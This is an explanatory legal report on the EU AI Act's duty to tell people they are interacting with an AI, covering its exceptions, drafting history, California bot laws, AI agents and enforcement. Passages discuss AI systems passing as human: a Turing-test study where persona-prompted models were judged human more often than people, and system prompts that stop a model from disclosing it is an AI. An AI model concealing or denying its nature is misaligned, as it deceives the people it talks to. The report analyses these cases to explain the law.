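# Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act: the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI

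## What Article 50(1) says and the bot-disclosure laws before it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the kind of risk they pose. Article 50 covers the risk that people do not realise AI is involved in what they see, hear or answer. Under its first paragraph, anyone who offers a chatbot, a voice assistant or a companion robot in the EU must build it so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

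In this report, "AI notice" means that information, and "interactive AI system" means a system meant to deal directly with people. No notice is necessary where a sensible person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, or where the law authorises the system for criminal investigation. Other paragraphs of Article 50 impose separate duties concerning emotion recognition, deepfakes, some published text and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

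### The text, clause by clause

The official text of Article 50(1), on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, begins "Providers shall ensure", so the duty falls on providers. The Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a booking assistant to hotels under the firm's brand, the firm is the provider and each hotel is a deployer, so Article 50(1) binds only the firm.

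In the same list of definitions, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the most important part of this definition. An out-of-office reply that goes to every sender involves no inference, so the Act does not cover it, even if it sounds human.

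The system must also be "intended to interact directly with natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider says in its instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. If a firm advertises a customer-service chatbot, the chatbot meets this condition.

Providers must design and develop the system "in such a way that the natural persons concerned are informed". The provider therefore has to build the notice into the product, and a contract term telling the customer to mention the AI seems a poor way to meet that duty. The paragraph does not specify a technique, and the notice only has to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. It does not have to name the underlying model, give the reason for using AI or offer a route to a human being. The paragraph also does not expressly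 require the system to answer truthfully when someone asks what it is.

The duty has two exceptions. The first, the obviousness exception, applies where it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are interacting with an AI, given the circumstances and the context of use. The second covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to safeguards for the rights of third parties. The duty still applies to these systems if the public can use them to report a crime.

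Article 50(5) requires the notice to reach people in a "clear and distinguishable manner", no later than the first interaction, and to meet the applicable accessibility requirements. A disclosure at the end of a call is too late, even if the delay did not harm the caller.

Article 50(1) has no mental element, so a provider can breach it without meaning to fool anyone. A breach also does not require that anyone was fooled or harmed. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that supervise AI systems under the Act, can act on a missing notice alone.

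### What the notice is for

Recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. They create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 132, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Recital 132*, names two risks, impersonation and deception, which can arise whether or not a system counts as high-risk. It also says providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

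The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026, "the Guidelines") give a longer list of aims. Paragraph 9, which concerns Article 50 as a whole, adds countering misinformation, fraud and manipulation at scale, and protecting democratic processes and trust in society. In paragraph 28, the Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to enable people to make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid relying on it too much, and trust it about as much as it deserves.

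The Commission attributes the aims in paragraph 28 to Recital 132, but the recital does not mention any of them. It refers to deception and impersonation, and the aims are the Commission's plausible interpretation of why deception matters.

The gap could matter in a dispute over the obviousness exception. If the only aim is to prevent deception, the exception makes sense, because a person who already knows that the voice on the line is a machine gains nothing from a notice. If the aim is also to prevent overreliance, a notice might still help someone who knows that a medical chatbot is software but follows its advice too readily. A court that followed paragraph 28 would therefore have more reason to read the exception narrowly than one that kept to the recital.

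### California's law of 2018

California legislated on undisclosed bots long before the EU did. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. It prohibits a particular kind of deceit, every element of which must be present, and unlike Article 50(1) it creates no general duty to disclose.

The California statute applies only when someone uses a bot to communicate online with another person in California. It defines a bot as "an automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. "Online" covers only public-facing websites and applications, including social networks, so the law does not cover telephone robots. The user of the bot must intend to give the other person a false idea of whether it is human, as a means of knowingly deceiving them about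 the "content of the communication". The user must also aim to bring about a sale or purchase in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election.

Under the California statute, a person who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable, provided that the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform. The statute puts no duty on service providers of online platforms, including web hosts and internet service providers.

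In the United States, a bot-disclosure law must comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Critics object that a person is usually speaking through the bot, so a duty to label its posts compels that person's speech and may help expose an author who wanted to stay anonymous. SB 1001 can be defended reasonably well because it covers only knowing deception in commerce or elections, and a one-line disclosure is enough to comply. The defense is stronger for sales than for votes, because American courts protect political speech, including some false political speech, much more than they protect advertising.

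This narrowness makes the law harder to enforce, because a prosecutor would have to prove what the bot's user was thinking about both the bot's identity and the content. The chapter that SB 1001 added to California's Business and Professions Code also does not specify an enforcer or a penalty.

A bill of 2025 would have changed most of this. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), by Assembly Member Wilson, kept the old prohibition and put a plain duty beside it. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it did three things:

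- disclose, when it first communicates with a person, that it is a bot and not a human being;
- answer truthfully any later question about whether it is a bot or a human;
- refrain from attempting to mislead anyone about its identity.

The bill dropped the intent requirement from this part of the law. Public prosecutors, from the Attorney General down to city attorneys, could have sought injunctions and a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. The clean text in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) also redefines "bot" as an automated account or application "that a reasonable person could believe is a human being" and whose posts are substantially all the output of generative AI. This definition would have excluded obvious machines. The EU covers roughly the same case with an exception, so the duty under Article 50(1) applies by default and a provider needs a reason to leave out the notice.

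AB 410 did not become law. A committee held it under submission on 29 August 2025, and a 26 April 2026 copy of AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed it as not enacted.

Other American laws take different approaches. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 required an ordinary business to disclose its use of generative AI only if the customer asked. That helps customers who are already suspicious but not those who are completely deceived, since they have no reason to ask. California's SB 243 of 2025 applies only to companion chatbots, which people use for something like a continuing relationship, and requires a notice where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking that the companion is human.

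### An honest shop chatbot under both laws

Suppose a shoe shop's website has a chat window headed "Customer service", where a language model writes the replies. The shop bought the chatbot from a software firm that markets it across the EU under the firm's own name. The chatbot gives correct sizes, prices and delivery times. It neither claims to be human nor discloses that it is an AI. A customer chats with it for ten minutes, mistakes it for a human shop assistant and buys a pair of boots.

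SB 1001 probably does not cover this, even if the customer is in California. A chat window may not be an "account" (AB 410 would have added the words "or application", presumably with cases like this in mind). Silence alone is weak evidence of an intent to mislead. An email in which the shop's manager hopes customers will think they are talking to a person would supply evidence of that intent, and the sale supplies the commercial aim. However, the statute also requires deception about the content of the message, and everything the chatbot wrote about the boots was true. A prosecutor could argue that the "content" includes an implied claim that a human wrote the message, but then the deceptions about identity and content would be the same, and it is hard to see why the legislature would have listed both.

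Neither the manager's email nor the accuracy of the sizes matters under Article 50(1). The product is an AI system, and its provider sells it for conversation with customers. The only open question is whether a reasonably observant shopper would have found it obvious that software was answering. If not, the missing notice is a breach from the first message of the first chat, before anyone has bought anything.

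The two laws also apply to different companies. SB 1001 applies to whoever uses the bot, here the shop, while Article 50(1) applies to the software firm, which should have built the notice in before selling the product. This makes sense because one firm may supply thousands of shops, and a single change to its design reaches all their customers.

### How the EU wording changed

The Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, with the duty in Article 52(1). The core of the duty has barely changed since. Providers were to design systems so that people would know they were interacting with an AI, with exceptions for obvious cases and for criminal investigation. The test of obviousness did change. The proposal exempted any case where the interaction with an AI was obvious from the circumstances and the context of use, but did not specify to whom it had to be obvious.

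The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, specified whose point of view determines whether it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI. Its drafts first referred to a "reasonable" person. On 23 September 2022 the Czech presidency, then chairing the talks, replaced that with the reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person of the present text. The presidency explained in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) that this is "a well-established benchmark taken from consumer protection law". Lawyers and judges could therefore draw on existing decisions. In the same draft, the Council amended the criminal-investigation exception to include the safeguards for third parties, mainly to match neighbouring paragraphs.

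The Council approved its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, according to the comparison in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023). Parliament kept the Commission's wording of the obviousness test but wanted the notice to be timely, clear and intelligible. Where appropriate and relevant, the notice would also have told people which functions used AI, whether a human oversaw the system, who was responsible for its decisions, and what rights they had to object or seek redress.

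The final negotiations kept the Council's observer but dropped Parliament's longer notice. Algolia's *Article 52*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, gives the duty in almost its final wording, under its old number. It includes the word "directly", which was not in the Commission's proposal and which narrows the range of systems covered. Parliament had asked for users to be told who is responsible for a chatbot, so anyone who argues that Article 50(1) entitles them to this has to explain why Parliament's request was not adopted. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has since changed paragraph 7 of Article 50, on codes of practice, but not paragraph 1.

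### What weight the Guidelines carry

Article 50(1) is short, so much depends on interpretation, and the fullest official interpretation is the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) appeared on 8 May 2026. On 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began to apply, the Commission approved the content of the final version and published it, but did not yet formally adopt it. The covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), states that formal adoption will follow when all the language versions are ready, and that the Guidelines are applicable "only from that moment". The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions.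 The page was last updated on 5 November 2026 but gives no date for the formal adoption.

Although the Guidelines are applicable, paragraph 5 states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A provider may depart from the Guidelines and defend its own reading, and a national court may agree.

The Guidelines will matter a good deal in practice, because the European Commission wrote them for the supervising authorities as well as for companies. There is also little other guidance on interactive systems, since the code of practice that accompanies Article 50 concerns the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. For interactive systems, companies can determine adequate measures themselves while taking the Guidelines into account, according to the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations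 for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

In places the Guidelines go further than Article 50(1). Under paragraph 31, for example, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or handling someone's correspondence, must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The first requirement restates Article 50(1), but nothing in the Article's wording corresponds to the second. The second requirement may be sensible, but a provider whose agent disclosed only that it was artificial would have a respectable argument before the Court that it had complied with the Article.

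## Which AI systems are covered, who must comply and who enforces the duty

### The four conditions

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". The European Commission splits this phrase into four conditions in paragraph 30 of the Guidelines. A product that fails any of them needs no AI notice.

The duty applies only to AI systems, such as a language model that answers customers' emails. A program that replies "We open at nine" to any message containing the word "hours" does not qualify, because it follows a rule that a person wrote in advance and infers nothing. Some website chatbots work this way, with buttons that lead to fixed answers, and the duty does not cover them even if their wording is friendly.

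The provider must also intend the system to interact, which requires a two-way exchange of information or actions with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". The person gives input, such as words, speech or a gesture, and the system responds to it in context. One prompt and one reply are enough. The AI may also start the exchange, so a voice bot that cold-calls people meets the condition. A spam filter does not meet it, even though its user can mark a message as spam, because the Commission treats that as one-time feedback.

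The interaction must be direct, meaning that the system itself communicates with the person, usually in real time or close to it. A chatbot that writes and sends its own replies interacts directly with the user. A tool that suggests wording to a call-centre worker does not interact directly with the caller, who hears only the worker.

Finally, the AI system must interact with a person, who can be a consumer or a professional. Article 50(1) does not apply if, for example, a shop's stock system orders goods from a supplier's system and no person is meant to see the messages.

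The Commission also lists products outside the duty, some of which are hard to derive from the four conditions. Recommender systems fit well enough, since users do not converse with them. Automated translation and "single-turn route-planning tools" fit less well, because one reply to one prompt, such as the translation of a typed sentence, counts as interaction under paragraph 30. The most likely explanation is that people treat a translation or a route as a result and do not imagine anyone answering them. A provider cannot safely rely on the list if its translation app also chats about grammar or its search engine writes its own answers. The list covers only search that retrieves information without generating or modifying content.

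### One support desk, four arrangements

Suppose an online shop wants AI to help with customer support. Who owes the notice depends on how the shop goes about it.

**The shop buys a chatbot that a vendor sells under the vendor's own name.** The vendor is responsible for the notice. The shop may connect the chatbot to its order system without becoming a provider, as long as it does not modify the chatbot. The Act applies to a vendor based outside the EU if it puts the chatbot on the EU market or if people use the chatbot's output there. The European Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use is not enough by itself.

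**If the shop builds a chatbot on another firm's model and launches it under its own name**, the shop is the provider and is responsible for the notice, even though it is the other firm's customer. The firm that supplies the model has no duty under Article 50(1). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split for AI agents, where the model and the system built on it are regulated separately and different companies may be responsible for them.

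A shop that buys a finished chatbot, adds its own logo and writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's first message) falls between these two cases. Under paragraph 11 of the Guidelines, a company that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The original provider remains responsible for the original system. The paragraph does not settle whether adding a logo and a prompt counts as a modification. The definition of a provider refers to someone who develops a system or has one developed, and a shop that relabels a finished product has hardly done either. The vendor therefore probably still owes the notice, but the shop would be unwise to rely on that.

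When staff read, correct and send AI drafts, nobody owes the customer a notice, because the customer is dealing with a member of staff who uses a tool. The staff do interact directly with the AI, so the tool's provider must notify them unless it is obvious that they are using an AI, as it usually will be to trained employees.

**If the software sends its own replies and staff could step in but rarely do**, the provider, whether the vendor or the shop, must give the customer a notice. The European Commission says the mere possibility of human review "should not be used to circumvent" the duty. If a conversation mixes AI and human replies, the notice must cover the AI replies, except those that staff, acting as the customer's main contact, have properly reviewed and sent.

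The word "properly" matters because a worker who approves three hundred drafts an hour by pressing a single key is hardly reviewing them. The Commission does not define proper review for Article 50(1), but in discussing AI-written news text under Article 50(4), it rejects cursory approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance. A market surveillance authority could reasonably apply the same test to Article 50(1).

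The quality of the review depends on the shop's staffing, which the vendor cannot see. If a drafting tool has a "send automatically" switch, it would be wise for the vendor to have that switch also turn on the notice.

### Why the duty binds the provider

Article 50(1) puts the duty on providers, whereas Article 50(3), on emotion recognition, and Article 50(4), on deepfakes, put theirs on deployers. The difference makes some sense, because whether a deepfake misleads anyone depends on where and how the deployer publishes it, while a chatbot is artificial whichever business uses it.

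The main argument for binding the provider is that one design change reaches every shop's customers, as in the shoe-shop example. A hairdresser who installs a booking bot does not need to know that Article 50 exists. The provider also knows what the product is and can test whether people notice the disclosure. Supervision is easier too, because an authority can deal with one vendor instead of several thousand salons.

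The argument against is that the deployer controls what the customer sees. It chooses the page heading and the name and photograph next to the chat window, and it may be able to hide a banner. It often writes the system prompt, which can stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI.

If a deployer removes the notice, it is unclear whether anyone has breached Article 50(1). The deployer has no duty under that paragraph. In paragraph 33 of the Guidelines, the European Commission makes the provider responsible for keeping people informed throughout the system's life, but only for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider". A provider could argue that the version without the notice is no longer its product.

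Other rules fill part of this gap. A deployer that changes the system enough and runs it under its own name may become a provider. EU consumer law also prohibits traders from misleading consumers, by action or omission, about the main characteristics of a product or service. That may help a customer, but not a job applicant or supplier who talks to the same software.

Binding the provider is the better default. Still, a short duty on deployers not to remove or obscure the notice would have burdened honest businesses very little. Without one, the safest course for a provider is to put the notice where the deployer can't change it through its web page or system prompt.

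### Open source, research and general-purpose models

The Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those covered by Article 50. Someone who publishes a complete open-source chatbot must therefore build in the notice. The duty does not apply to publishing only a component, such as a model or a software library, because a component is not a system. A firm that downloads the model and puts it in a chat window under its own name becomes the provider.

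One of the Act's two exclusions for research, Article 2(6), exempts systems that people develop and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The European Commission gives the example of researchers who want to know whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. They may leave out the notice, which would ruin the experiment, but research ethics and data protection law still apply. If they later offer the same system to the public for another purpose, they must add the notice.

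Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A start-up can try its voice bot on its own engineers without a notice, but it cannot rely on this exclusion to try the bot on a dentist's patients.

Article 50(1) refers to AI systems, so it does not cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms use to build products. A model by itself has no chat window or telephone line where a notice could be given. Once a company turns the model into a chatbot, the chatbot is a system and the duty applies.

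How a chatbot answers "Are you human?" depends heavily on how the model's developer trained the model, yet the developer has no duty under Article 50(1) unless it also provides the chatbot. The European Commission encourages model developers to build in ways of identifying interactive systems. It adds that for the most powerful models, those that present what the Act calls systemic risk, such measures may form part of the developer's separate duty to reduce that risk.

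### AI agents

The Act does not define "agent", but Nannini and colleagues argue that an AI agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system. They note that in early 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising parts of the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents. Paragraph 31 of the Guidelines now provides some.

Under that paragraph, Article 50(1) covers an agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with anyone else while it carries out a task. An agent that books a table might send its request to a restaurant's reservation software, with no human involved, or it might email the restaurant, where a waiter reads the message. The agent's provider often cannot know in advance which will happen, so the European Commission wants providers to design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever contact with a person is reasonably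 likely. The same applies if the agent works through a chain of other agents, one of which eventually interacts with a person.

The agent should also identify itself to its own user at each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

Paragraph 31 refers to agents "capable" of interacting with people, which is wider than Article 50(1)'s reference to systems "intended" to do so. The difference will not matter in most cases, since a firm that advertises an agent for handling correspondence plainly intends it to write to people. It could matter if a coding agent unexpectedly emails a stranger to ask about a bug. The provider could say that it never intended such contact, and the Commission would presumably answer that the contact was reasonably likely.

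The Commission also wants an agent to disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. The law firm Stephenson Harwood tells clients in its *EU AI Act Update* that an agent "must" do this, but the text of Article 50(1) does not require it. The Commission justifies the disclosure by the delegation of authority and by accountability for what the agent does, neither of which the Article mentions. Parliament's unsuccessful amendment, which would have required that people be told who was responsible for a system's decisions, also counts against reading such a duty into the text.

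A defender of the demand could appeal to the duty's purpose, since Recital 132 mentions impersonation and an agent that conceals whom it represents can mislead people about who is dealing with them. Agency law, the body of rules on acting for someone else, offers a stronger practical argument. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that when an agent discloses its principal and has authority to make the contract, the contract is between the principal and the third party, who can judge whether the principal is likely to perform. If the agent does not disclose its principal, the third party can treat the agent as the principal. That works when the agent is a person with assets, but a restaurant cannot usefully sue a piece of software for a missed booking.

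There is some evidence that people affected by the actions of AI agents need more help than they get. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined a collection of artifacts from agentic AI and found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of them. Those third parties rarely got notice of the act, an identifier for it or a way to challenge it. This supports disclosure as a policy, but it does not justify reading into the law words that the legislature left out.

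Agency law also offers an argument against the disclosure that paragraph 31 demands, because it attaches consequences to silence about the principal but does not forbid it. Someone who sends an agent to ask clinics about the price of a treatment may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and paragraph 31 contains no exception for that. The demand is best treated as good practice, especially where the agent is about to conclude a contract.

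### Supervision, complaints and fines

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the AI Office also supervises systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems used by EU institutions.

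In the support desk example above, a shop that builds its chatbot on another company's model answers to a national authority. If the shop buys the chatbot from the company that developed the model, that company answers to the AI Office. The AI Office oversees ChatGPT because OpenAI provides both the model and the chatbot. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine.

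Authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think that a breach has occurred complain, so a consumer group or a competitor can complain about a chatbot even if it was not misled itself. Where the AI Office is in charge, it must follow Article 75c, which the Digital Omnibus added. Before it adopts a non-compliance decision, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering.

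The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion faces at most €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million faces at most €120,000. EU institutions face up to €750,000.

These fines are maximums. When setting the amount, authorities must consider the gravity, duration and consequences of the breach, the company's cooperation, and whether it acted negligently or intentionally. A company can breach the duty without intending to, but intent can raise the fine.

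### Application dates and enforcement so far

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to every interactive AI system on the EU market, including those launched years earlier. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers more time only for Article 50(2), the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that paragraph. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the same December date for Article 50(2) and for the new prohibitions that the Omnibus added, but not for Article 50(1).

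Many governments were late in designating their market surveillance authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission may bring infringement proceedings against member states that missed the deadline. As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the Act, considered the status of designations clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six.

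Denmark had still not designated an authority when the duty began to apply. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that a bill to do so had lapsed because of the general election in March. Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. A citizen would have had the same problem with a missing notice on a Danish shop's own chatbot. A business federation also complained that companies had to comply with the rules but there was no authority they could ask for advice.

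Other countries were further along. Italy has made its national cybersecurity agency the main authority, and a German draft law gives that role to the Federal Network Agency, according to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, has published advice for providers on Article 50(1). The advice, *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, follows the Guidelines closely and, like them, requires a system to disclose that it is an AI when a user asks. The Article does not expressly require this, so the non-binding Guidelines are already influencing supervision.

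Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that enforcement is now a bigger challenge for the single market than national rules are.

No complaint, investigation or fine under Article 50(1) appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission's best-known inquiries are its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and the companies' responses, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk, citing the New York Times, notes that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. Because the unit is so small and some national authorities are only just starting work, the lack of a known case in four months is weak evidence that chatbot providers are complying.

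## When no notice is required: obvious cases and criminal investigations

The obviousness exception depends on what a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would notice. In EU consumer law, courts call this hypothetical person the "average consumer".

The Court of Justice set the formula in *Gut Springenheide* (1998). A German company had sold eggs in packs marked "six-grain", with a slip inside praising the effect of the feed, although the six cereals made up only 60% of the feed mix. A German court asked whether it should find out what actual shoppers believed or apply an objective standard. The Court of Justice told it to consider the presumed expectations of the average consumer. Judges can usually do this without a survey, but they may order one in a difficult case.

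The test is therefore what people can fairly be expected to notice. One customer mistaking a chatbot for a human does not prove that it needed a notice, and a provider cannot justify leaving out the notice by showing that its own engineers can tell the chatbot is an AI.

### What the provider has to show

Under paragraph 42 of the Guidelines, the provider must "assess and demonstrate" that it is obvious to people that they are interacting with an AI. The provider first identifies the audience, which includes the intended users and anyone else reasonably likely to encounter the system. For example, the audience of a museum robot designed for adults also includes visiting school classes. The provider then considers how informed and observant an average member of that audience is, given their familiarity with AI, their language and their culture. The European Commission expects less of an audience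 that includes children, older people or people with disabilities, and more of trained professionals.

The provider then asks whether it would be obvious to that average member that they are interacting with an AI. Visible mechanical parts or a robotic voice make this more obvious, while a natural voice, highly personal replies or a photograph of a human beside the chat window make it less obvious. The Commission would limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" in the average person's mind.

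That phrase can't be converted into a percentage of users, because it describes the doubt of a single hypothetical person. The Commission also doesn't specify what evidence a provider needs. The safest course is probably to test the product on members of its actual audience, including those least familiar with AI, and to keep the results.

### The Commission's examples

A code assistant available only to professional developers needs no notice, because they do not expect code suggestions to come from a human. If the provider opens the same assistant to teenagers learning to program, it can no longer rely on the developers' expertise to justify giving no notice.

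An internal assistant for HR or IT questions is also exempt, provided that the staff have training and know they are using AI. An employee who messages "IT support" and gets a reply from "Sam" may not know that Sam is an AI. The Commission added the internal assistant example after the May draft. In its comments on that draft, the software association BSA (2026) had asked for exemptions for certain business-to-business and professional uses.

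In its May draft, the European Commission (2026) treated every AI-enabled non-playable character (a video game character that no player controls) as obviously AI. The stricter final version exempts these characters only in single-player games where it is clear that nobody else can take part, and only if the AI is obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. The first condition is sensible, since a talkative stranger in an online game could easily be another player. Under the second, it matters who actually plays the game, as a games lawyer also points out in Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules*.

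The trade association Video Games Europe (2026) had welcomed the draft's example and wanted the Commission to exclude AI-enabled games from Article 50 altogether, because players know that game worlds are fictional. But players who know this can still be wrong about whether a person is typing a character's lines. The association also suggested that putting on a virtual-reality headset makes the AI obvious, but a human may still be speaking through an avatar in a scene the user knows is artificial. The Commission kept realistic avatars in virtual reality on its list of systems that need a notice.

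A robot pet that closely resembles a real animal also needs a notice. Most adults would quickly realize it is a robot, but some of these pets are given to people with dementia, who may not.

The helpdesk chatbot is the example with the widest commercial effect. It needs a notice because customers may think a human wrote its replies. ACT, which represents small app developers, disputed this in its *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026), arguing that European consumers widely understand that customer service uses conversational AI, so a "help bot" label with an initial AI disclosure is more than enough. ACT did not ask to drop the notice, although its premise could support doing so. The Commission answers in the final text that people who know chatbots exist do not necessarily recognise them. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, 98–99%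 of participants recognised an unlabelled chatbot, but in a survey of 503 UK adults, 62.6% had been unsure whether they faced a human or an AI.

### How well people can tell

The Commission also justifies its strictness by saying that people find it increasingly hard to tell an AI from a human. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Turing-test study by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each participant chatted by text with a human and an AI system on a split screen, then decided which was the human. The conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates and the rest paid online participants.

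If participants could not tell the difference, they would pick the AI about half the time. The researchers gave some models a persona, an instruction to play a particular human character with its own writing style.

| System | Judged human with a persona | Judged human without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |

Participants picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked the two older baselines much less often: GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23%.

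The study understates the problem in one respect, because the participants knew that one of the two was a machine and had a human to compare it with. A helpdesk customer has neither advantage. The models are also old by now. However, the highest scores depended on instructions to play a human, which an honest business has no reason to write. The test also removed everyday clues, such as the app's name or the chat window's heading. Those clues count under Article 50(1), which expressly refers to the circumstances and context of use. The study is good evidence that the conversation alone no longer makes an AI obvious, but it is of little help in judging a product with "AI" in its name.

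*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, but a provider should not assume that people will recognise a chatbot when it uses one of the EU's smaller languages.

Jones and Bergen tested only text. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2026), from an association of large banks, points out that a telephone voice assistant may start with a robotic voice and become more human-like as its developer improves it. The final Guidelines do not address this case directly, but the provider's responsibility lasts throughout the system's life. A provider that relied on the robotic voice to make the AI obvious should therefore add a notice when it changes the voice.

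AFME also asked whether deployers can use the exception. They do not need it, because the duty applies to providers. A bank that launches its own voice bot is a provider and can use the exception.

### A chatbot app openly sold as AI

Suppose a company offers the public an app called "AI Chat", which its page in the app store describes as an AI chatbot. The app opens with an empty text box and no notice. The Commission does not include this case among its examples, but its reasoning in paragraph 45 suggests an answer:

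1. People who know that AI chatbots exist do not necessarily recognise one when they use it.
2. The public includes children, older people, people with disabilities and people who know little about AI, for whom the AI may be less obvious.
3. A provider cannot rely on the exception if such people may use the system.

A system open to the public therefore needs a notice. The Commission adds that the exception should be read narrowly because it takes away people's right to be informed.

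The first premise is true but matters little here. Unlike a shop's customer, who did not ask for an AI, someone who downloads "AI Chat" chose one and does not need to recognise it from the style of its replies.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Article 50(1) refers to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and many people in any audience will be less observant than that. EU consumer law protects vulnerable groups through a separate rule in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. If a practice is likely to distort only a vulnerable group's behaviour, and the trader could have foreseen this, a court judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. Article 50(1) contains no such rule. Recital 132 mentions age and disability, but as something to consider when implementing the duty, which more naturally concerns how to word and present a notice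 than whether to give one.

The Commission can reasonably reply that consumer law also adjusts the average consumer to the group that a practice targets, so an app popular with twelve-year-olds should meet the standard of an average twelve-year-old. Recital 132 also supports some attention to these users. But this reply justifies a lower expectation of the audience, as in the May draft, not a complete bar on public systems. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* noted that the draft used the average member of the target audience for Article 50(1), but required deepfake assessments to account for the diversity of the people exposed. The final version makes the two tests much more alike.

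A complete bar would also mean that the exception almost never applied outside workplaces, since children and older people can use nearly any consumer product. Yet the Commission's examples exempt the single-player game characters described above and AI built into home appliances that only helps to operate them, although whole families use ovens and washing machines. The Guidelines fit these examples best if a public system can qualify when even vulnerable users would find the AI obvious. That test is still strict, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists the restrictive reading among the key additions to the draft.

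The provider of an app called "AI Chat" would have a good case before the Court of Justice that no notice is required, because an average person who downloads an AI chatbot has no reason to expect a human. Its case would be weaker before a market surveillance authority that follows the Guidelines, because some users, such as an older man whose grandson installed the app, may never have seen the store page.

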